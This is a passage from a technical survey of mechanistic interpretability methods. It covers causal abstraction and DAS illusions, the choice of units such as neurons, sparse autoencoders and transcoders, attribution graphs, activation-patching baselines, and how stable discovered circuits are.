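Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that stores two values: whether w = x, and the final answer. It has no component for whether y = z, but y = z exactly when the two stored values agree, so an invertible translation gives us a variable for it. The circuit therefore counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. However, to change whether w = x without changing whether y = z, we have to change both stored values. Most people would probably say that the circuit doesn't really work this way. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about which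 explanations are useful, not which algorithms the circuit implements.

They also stress that the maps in the theorem are contrived and were strikingly hard to learn. That is fair for the identity of w, but the reversible network learned the equality variables and the IOI variable without much trouble.

### Restricting the alignment map

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only rotations, as DAS originally did, because the theorem's construction needs a much more flexible map. But then the researcher has to assume that the network stores variables along straight directions, which is one of the things we want to find out. The researcher may also miss variables that the network uses, but lifting the restriction could lead them to find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

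How serious this is depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle as evidence against the idea that variables are stored along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues take the same research to show that some linear features need more than one dimension, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane. They accept that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear codes, but know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores this way.

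Restricting the map further, to whole neurons only, seems to exclude too much. *Parasite Features* (2026), a paper on causal abstraction through spurious pathways, notes that researchers typically consider this assumption too strong for deep networks. The restriction also doesn't make explanations unique, because the matches that Méloux and colleagues counted already used whole neurons.

Stronger assumptions can guarantee a unique answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) mentions sparse shift autoencoders, a method that identifies directions in activation space up to their order and scale. This guarantee holds only if the method's assumptions do, and the same is true of the anchors that Saulus and colleagues use to make their factors essentially unique. A researcher would need separate evidence that a given language model satisfies the assumptions.

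### When swapping a direction misleads

Even a linear map can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping activations along a direction can change a model's behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. The swap then appears to locate a variable in a place the model doesn't normally use.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has one input, x, and three hidden neurons:

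- h₁ = x, but nothing later in the network uses it;
- h₂ = 0 on every input;
- h₃ = x.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. In normal operation, only h₃ carries information to the output.

We now swap activations along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). The DAS formula gives new activations of (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output. The outputs match in this way for any pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, although the direction doesn't involve h₃. The unused neuron h₁ supplies the information about the source, and the dormant neuron h₂ passes it to the output.

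Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) wrote a reply defending DAS. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a match, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues report a further argument from the reply, that explanations found with DAS still let researchers predict and control the model. (Atticus Geiger was an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.)

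Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved by stating what an explanation is for. That seems right for someone who only wants to control the network, since swapping along the misleading direction works perfectly. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network normally computes its output, because the network uses h₃ and the swap suggests a different answer. In this example, we can easily check by setting h₁ and h₂ to zero. The output stays the same, so the network doesn't need either of them. The same test would be less conclusive in a large model with backup components.

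More generally, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an observed effect may reflect properties of the intervention procedure itself. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which the intervention produces the right answer for whatever algorithm we propose.

### Testing explanations on new inputs

A map that works by looking up labels should fail on inputs it has never seen. Sutter and colleagues found something like this on the IOI task. IIA was low when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to learn the map. The maps did well in their main results, which also used separate test sentences. So the test inputs have to differ in a way that a map can't handle by memorising names, and holding out some sentences at random isn't enough.

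Geiger and colleagues treat generalisation as central to a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as explain its behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two answers are the same. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also manage with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should doubt that she uses this general algorithm.

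There is some evidence that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located causal variables using only linear maps and found that locating them helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two others should still be able to do so if the currency changes. A researcher choosing between two explanations with the same IIA could prefer the one that better predicts behaviour on such variants.

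But testing on new inputs wouldn't settle the choice between circuits in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every perfect circuit is right on all of them. The researcher would have to use a different kind of test, such as further interventions or predictions about what the network does after more training.

### Accepting more than one explanation

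Another response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, perhaps it doesn't matter that another one does too.

Several explanations are easiest to accept together when they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by design, comparing only explanations that concern the same behaviour and use the same kind of simplification. They also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit solves the problem. In their experiments, it didn't single out one explanation, and they question dismissing a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest stricter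 criteria instead, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They did not test whether these criteria would leave only one explanation.

Whether the ambiguity matters also depends on what the researcher plans to do. Any of the 85 perfect circuits can be used to predict the XOR network's output on its four inputs. But to stop the network from computing XOR, the researcher would need to remove a necessary circuit, meaning one that overlaps all 85, because disabling just one perfect circuit may leave another that still works. In a network this small, a computer can find a necessary circuit by checking the complete list of perfect circuits, but nobody has that list for a large network.

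## How does the choice of units shape the circuit that is found?

A search can draw boundaries only between units, so the choice of units can change the circuit it finds even when the model, behaviour and test stay the same. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained circuits about a hundred times smaller just by describing the same part of a network with different units.

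### What grouping saves and what it costs

The time needed to try every circuit grows exponentially with the number of units, so grouping units makes the search much smaller. Pythia-70M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI, has six layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP of 2,048 neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also trained 32,768 features at each of 18 places in this model.

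| Units | Number in Pythia-70M | Possible circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLPs | 54 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Edges | 3,580 | about 10¹⁰⁷⁸ |
| MLP neurons | 12,288 | about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |
| Learned features | about 590,000 | about 10¹⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ |

The edges run between heads, MLPs, the embedding and the output. A head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies, and each can receive its own edges.

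A computer that tested a billion circuits a second would finish the first row in about seven months and make no noticeable progress on the others.

But a search over whole MLPs has to keep or remove all 2,048 neurons in an MLP together. If a behaviour depends on ten of them, the smallest circuit it can find still includes the other 2,038. Similarly, if a head has two unrelated functions, a search over whole heads can't include one without the other.

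In practice, nobody tries every circuit, so the number of tests matters more than the number of subsets. ACDC needs one test per edge, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that testing edges one by one scales poorly to large models. Many researchers now estimate the effects instead. If m is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, and a is a unit's activation, then

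effect of patching the unit ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit at once, which makes it practical to search 590,000 features. But Marks and colleagues found that the estimate understated the effects of some units in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two runs.

### Neurons and directions

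Smaller units don't always give a more detailed version of the same circuit. Suppose a network stores two quantities, f and g, in two neurons:

h₁ = f + g and h₂ = f − g.

A behaviour depends on h₁ + h₂, which equals 2f, so g doesn't affect it. With f = 3 and g = 1, the neurons' activations are 4 and 2, which sum to 6. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the sum to 2, and setting h₂ to zero lowers it to 4. A search over neurons must therefore keep both.

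We can instead describe the same activations using two directions. The first coordinate is (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals f, and the second is (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals g. Setting the second coordinate to zero gives both neurons an activation of 3, and their sum is still 6. A search over directions therefore keeps one of the two units and leaves out g.

Neither circuit is a refinement of the other. When we split an MLP into neurons, every circuit of whole MLPs can still be written as a circuit of neurons. But we can't get these directions by splitting or grouping neurons, because each direction involves both neurons and vice versa.

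Directions aren't always better than neurons. If another behaviour depends only on h₁, a search over neurons keeps one unit, while a search over these directions must keep both directions. The number of units in a circuit depends on how well they suit the behaviour, so a circuit of 100 features isn't necessarily simpler than one of 200 neurons.

### Heads, edges and positions

A circuit of attention heads is easiest to interpret if each head has a single function. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. They also report that a whole layer seems too coarse a unit, and that some representations may be spread over several layers.

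When the units are edges, the circuit can include a head's connection to one later head and leave out its connection to another. This is finer than keeping or removing the whole head. However, an edge carries everything the first head sends to the second, so if that includes both f and g, the search can't separate them.

A search can also distinguish token positions, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit. Otherwise, an edge that matters at only one position has to stay in the circuit at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery (2025)* reports that distinguishing positions gives a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness. Distinguishing positions also multiplies the number of units, and it requires corresponding positions to play the same role in every prompt. Templates make this easy, but in ordinary text the fifth word of one sentence usually plays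 a different role from the fifth word of another. For data without templates, Marks and colleagues added up each unit's effects over all positions, which loses the distinction between positions.

### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to describe activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It splits an activation vector x into

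x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce. Training makes ε small while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero.

This approach assumes that the network represents concepts as directions and that only a few concepts are relevant at a time. If so, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap (superposition). An SAE could then find f and g in the earlier example without anyone specifying them.

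The units also depend on training choices. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case where SAEs trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes neurons, which the architecture supplies, from features, which the interpreter learns, and so treats a graph of features as a hypothesis about the computation.

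A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore describes the MLP's computation as well as its activations, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another through the MLP. *DifFRACT (2026)* compared transcoders and SAEs in an image generator. The two had the same design and training, except that the SAEs reconstructed an MLP's output from that output itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. At the same sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more so.

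### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which describe how a model produces its output on a single prompt. They worked with an 18-layer model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder to replace the MLPs.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps.
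3. Hold these fixed, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Draw an edge between each pair of active features that affect each other directly. Its strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two. Because everything else is fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.
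5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges simple to calculate, but the graph then cannot explain why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended there because the previous word was "Aunt". The IOI circuit uses attention heads as units and always includes the MLPs, so it can explain attention but not what the MLPs compute.

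Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs, while a feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. On one prompt, the average path through the graph from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer.

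The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism.

### How much the error terms contain

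An error node affects later units but is itself unexplained, so any explanation that passes through one is incomplete, even if the graph has few nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the gap in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or input tokens rather than from errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than at error nodes. In a representative pair of graphs, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. So even with the CLT, about 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes.

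Pruning a graph leaves more of the computation unexplained. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the graph at the default setting had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. In a harder case, where a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

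Without the error nodes, the replacement model is much less reliable. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar result for SAEs, in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Changing only the units

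Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model has to choose, for example, "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ablated units by setting them to their average activations, and measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 (every unit ablated) to 1 (the full model). Fewer than 100 feature nodes were enough to recover most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half of it.

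This comparison is weaker evidence for features than it looks, for two reasons. First, the feature circuits could include SAE error nodes, each of which contains a whole vector of activity that the SAE leaves unexplained. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with single neurons unfair. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely. The 86-node circuit they examined in detail included some error nodes and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

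Second, most of the "neurons" were individual coordinates of the same vectors that the SAEs described, such as an MLP's output, rather than the hidden neurons that people usually mean by the word. An MLP's output is a weighted mixture of its hidden neurons, so a single coordinate may have no particular role.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, with hidden MLP neurons as the units. With the same search method, these circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, though SAE features still gave somewhat smaller ones. When they switched to a better estimate of each unit's effect, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the gap with SAE features closed. So part of the apparent advantage of features came from the search method rather than the units.

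They also looked for connections between neurons. The 1,000 most important neurons have up to 500,000 edges between them on a single prompt, and it took roughly 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%. A circuit can therefore have few neurons and still be far too complicated to read.

Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures. But they selected neurons by how active they were, while Arora and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the output. A very active neuron may have little effect on the behaviour being studied, so the earlier result is weak evidence against neurons.

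Circuits with different units can still lead to similar explanations. Arora and colleagues traced how a version of Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. The agreement is encouraging and shows that neurons can support the same explanation. But people selected and grouped the neurons by hand, already knowing which groups to expect, so it doesn't show that the two methods found the same boundary independently.

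In other cases, two dictionaries for the same model have given very different results. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to make small models write a chosen rhyme by activating a feature that promotes it. For one family of rhymes in Qwen3-0.6B, the highest probability of the chosen word was 0.0091 with one transcoder and 0.0000015 with another. Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect "belongs to the transcoder, not the model". The effect also depends on which feature is activated. In one test, changing the feature increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability.

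### Should the question decide the units?

One view is that the right units depend on the question being asked. Davies and Khakzar borrow a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. Someone studying the algorithm may want to use a variable spread over hundreds of neurons as a single unit, but studying the physical parts may require knowing what each neuron does.

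Learned features provide some evidence for this view, because they come in different sizes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. When the researchers wanted a general "say 'during'" unit, they grouped related features by hand, because training the dictionary had not identified the level of detail they needed.

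Practical uses are another reason to choose units by purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. Removing features that a person judged to be about gender raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing neurons instead raised it to 75.5%. Readable features were useful because a person had to decide what to remove, whether or not the network itself uses them as units.

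### Do some units reflect how the network computes?

The opposing view is that some units are closer than others to the steps the network performs. The best argument for hidden neurons is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. An MLP's output coordinates have no such role, and the network could perform essentially the same computation if we rotated them and adjusted the surrounding weights to match. This probably explains why hidden neurons gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates in Arora and colleagues' experiments.

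*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features were nearly copies of individual neurons, although these dictionaries weren't designed to find neurons. Such features made up about half of the active features in late layers but were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. They used one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. That layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if we count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 78% of these were copies of neurons. When each had a million, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

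That last result partly fits both views. Almost 98% of the million features did not reappear after retraining, so most of them are poor candidates for units that the network uses. But only 48% of those that did reappear were copies of neurons, and we don't know what the rest correspond to.

In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 using either all the features or only the copies of neurons, but just 0.05 using only the other features. This test favours neurons by construction, because the MLP's response is exactly the sum of its neurons' responses. The results from retraining are better evidence, because changing the random starting values doesn't favour neurons.

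For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, two quite different choices of units, neurons and transcoder features, led to nearly the same boundary. Earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons among the features of three transcoders, and only these features had strong effects on addition. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

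However, neurons don't seem to be enough for everything. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects it, then checked which text activated that unit most strongly. The chosen transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons that each had several meanings. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses these combinations.

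Two dictionaries can describe a layer about equally well with very different units, so training a dictionary can't by itself settle which units to use. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's features to the directions of neurons instead of randomly, the share that ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder still reached the same training loss, and did so faster.

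The example with f and g suggests why both views can be partly right. If h₁ and h₂ are hidden neurons, the network computes f + g and f − g as separate steps, so the neurons are real units of the computation. But the behaviour uses only their sum, in which g cancels, so it depends only on f. An explanation of how the network produces these activations therefore needs both neurons, though the direction for f is enough to explain what the behaviour depends on.

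## How does the choice of baseline in activation patching decide what is inside?

A patching experiment tests a unit by replacing its activation with another value, called the baseline. If the model's behaviour changes, the unit counts as inside the circuit. The result depends on the baseline, so the same neuron can look essential when we set it to zero and irrelevant when we set it to its average. Researchers make some choices in these experiments only to save computing time, but they have to choose a baseline to test which units matter.

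### Clean run, corrupted run, patched run

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". To find the units that deal with the landmark, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". This is the corrupted run.
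3. Run one of the two prompts again, but give one unit the activation it had on the other prompt.
4. Measure how far the output has moved, for example with the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other unit.

The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a location, so a unit that responds only to those features has the same activation in both runs, and patching it has no effect. If we use the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the experiment finds units that track the language and may miss those that track the landmark.

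### One neuron, five verdicts

Suppose half of all prompts are in English and half in Italian, and one neuron's activation is 10 on English prompts and 0 on Italian ones. The model answers "Rome" if this activation is above 2 and "Roma" otherwise. On "The Colosseum is in", the activation is 10. We replace this activation and leave everything else unchanged.

| Baseline | New activation | Is the answer still "Rome"? | Does the neuron belong to the circuit? |
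|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No | Yes |
| Mean over all prompts | 5 | Yes | No |
| Resampled from a random prompt | 0 or 10 | Half the time | Depends on the cut-off |
| Paired with "The Louvre is in" | 10 | Yes | No |
| Paired with "Il Colosseo è dentro" | 0 | No | Yes |

In this network, zero represents "Italian", although it is supposed to represent "no information". The mean isn't neutral either. Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean of 5 preserves the answer only because the threshold is 2. If the threshold were 7, mean ablation would break the behaviour. The mean is also a value that no prompt produces in this neuron. Conmy and colleagues cite an earlier argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that can occur, which is one reason to use values from other inputs.

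The mean also depends on which prompts we average over. If we use only English prompts, the mean is 10, and ablation has no effect. Wang and colleagues used a similarly narrow baseline for the IOI circuit. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so ablation removed only the information that varies across those sentences. A head that only signals that the next word should be a name would still do so after ablation, so the search would leave it out of the circuit.

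In one tiny compiled transformer, the baseline alone decides whether an edge belongs to the correct circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined this network, on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, their greedy search over edges. At each position, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries each character's position to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero erases the positions and the network fails.

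Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit even though they ran ACDC with patches from other prompts. This mismatch explains why ACDC did badly on compiled networks with those patches but perfectly with zeros. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges that matter under patches from other prompts, ACDC and two other methods all recovered it perfectly, so the earlier poor scores did not reflect the quality of the search.

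### Corrupting and restoring

In the third step of the procedure, the researcher can rerun either prompt. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run (often called noising) shows what breaks the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) shows what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. Suppose the right answer depends only on two units, A and B.

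| How the answer depends on A and B | Corrupt one unit in the clean run | Restore one unit in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (an OR gate) | No change | The answer recovers |
| It takes both (an AND gate) | The answer breaks | No change |

The two experiments in each row put the network in the same kind of state, with one unit clean and the other corrupted. With an OR gate, that state gives the right answer, which is no change from the clean run but restores the behaviour lost in the corrupted run.

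Restoring also favours units in later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while restoring identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

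A head and its backup act roughly as an OR gate. When we corrupt the head, the backup usually replaces only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so we may still detect the head. But in GPT-2 small, the name movers' backups replaced nearly all of the lost effect.

Most automated searches only corrupt activations. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) modified three of these searches to restore activations as well, and tested them on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including IOI. At equal sizes, removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the network more than removing one found by corrupting alone, which suggests that the combined search found backup components the other missed. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. With 1,000 edges on IOI, two ACDC circuits differed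 by about 22 more edges on average when the search only corrupted than when it did both.

But when Chen and colleagues ran the circuits in isolation, the two kinds were about equally faithful. A circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the output, so a faithfulness test can't detect that the others are missing.

They also sorted edges by comparing the two directions. Edges that appeared only when restoring should belong to OR gates, and those that appeared only when corrupting should belong to AND gates. In the IOI circuit, the OR edges mostly came from heads of the same class, while the AND edges typically came from different classes. This is what we would expect if OR gates combine backups and AND gates combine steps that work together. However, the sorting goes wrong if one search keeps many more edges than the other.

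### Noise or another prompt?

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, so they don't have to write a second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this to replacing those words with similar ones. In all their main experiments, they restored clean activations in a corrupted run.

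They first tested the well-known claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the dataset behind that claim and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last word of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replaced words. When they varied how many layers they restored at once, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacing words did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave the more concentrated effect.

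They then looked for the heads of the IOI circuit by corrupting only the second mention of the subject and measuring each head's effect on the probability of the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they replaced the name, they detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two negative name movers. When they added noise instead, they detected none of the name movers, two of the S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers.

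The choice of words to corrupt mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead, almost every combination of method and metric detected all three name movers. Changing the second mention of the subject mostly reveals how the model selects the name to output, while changing the first two names reveals where it processes the names themselves.

Zhang and Nanda argue that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names, 26% and 21%. When a name was replaced instead, they kept their usual pattern and attended to the other name, which was now the right answer. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only 49% of it after noise. This is good evidence against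 using noise in the IOI task, where we know what the heads normally do, but weaker evidence about factual recall, where we don't.

### What the metric can miss

One negative name mover went undetected because the probability had too little room to fall. With replaced names, the model gave the original answer a probability of 0.03 on average, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring this head lowered it by 0.022, most of what was possible, but detection required a fall of 0.027. The logit difference can fall below zero, and with that metric Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers.

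Probabilities also exaggerate effects near a tipping point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead too. In a corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that indiscriminately damages the model lowers the wrong answer's logit and looks like a partial recovery. They recommend checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

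### Published circuits under other tests

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any test of a circuit: the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to corrupt or restore, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

They then varied these choices for the IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. The scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, to above 100%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The score fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of a mean, and when they ignored token positions. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions,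 so the closest test of their claim ablates all other edges. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's logit difference is typically larger than the full model's.

The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on one prompt, while the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1 on another. If we average first, the circuit recovers 4/4.5, or 89%. If we divide first, it recovers (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first, partly because a few prompts have a model difference near zero and yield percentages in the tens of thousands. Averaging first seems more sensible, but large errors on individual prompts can cancel out when they go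 in opposite directions.

The most extreme case is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports a famous player plays. The circuit was never right when the patches came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, but it did far better with mean activations. A patch from another prompt removes the original information but also supplies that prompt's answer, which competes with the output of a circuit that leaves out some of the relevant edges. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers were trying to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.

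### Estimating patches with gradients

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches, which makes large searches practical. The estimates are exact if the metric changes linearly between the two activations.

Suppose a neuron is like the one in the table, except that the model's score for "Rome" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 2 and then stays at 1. Changing the activation from 10 to 0 lowers the score by 1. But the curve is flat at 10, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero, and the estimate misses a neuron that is necessary for the behaviour.

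Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. With ten evenly spaced points (9.5, 8.5 and so on down to 0.5), only the last two lie on the slope, where the gradient is 0.5. The average gradient is 0.1, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives the correct effect, −1. This takes ten gradient calculations instead of one.

OR gates cause a similar problem. Suppose that units A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the score is their sum, capped at 1. In the clean run the sum is 2, so a small change in either unit has no effect, and both gradients are zero. Chen and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a search that ranks edges by gradients in the clean run finds none of an OR gate's edges. A greedy search finds only the edge it tries last. If we instead use integrated gradients and move A and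 B from 1 to 0 together, each gets half the credit.

Ranking units by their individual effects also leaves out their combined effects. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The largest effects were respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time.

### Does the circuit survive a new sample of prompts?

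A circuit may also change when a researcher draws new prompts from the same templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measured how much circuits from different samples overlap, across four models and three tasks. It compared EAP-IG, a popular search method that scores edges with integrated gradients, with a revised version called CEAP. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did and were about as faithful, so some of the instability probably comes from how EAP-IG estimates effects.

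Better estimates cannot remove all of the variation between circuits, because an edge's importance differs from one prompt to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found this by calculating exact effects in GPT-2 small for IOI and for the task of continuing a range of years. A search averages these effects over a sample of prompts and then applies a cut-off, so small differences in the average can produce different circuits. For example, if an edge has an effect of 1 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the cut-off is 0.3, the edge has a roughly even chance of being included when the sample is 100 prompts. The paper accepts that there may be a stable core that its measure, which counts all edges equally, does not show.

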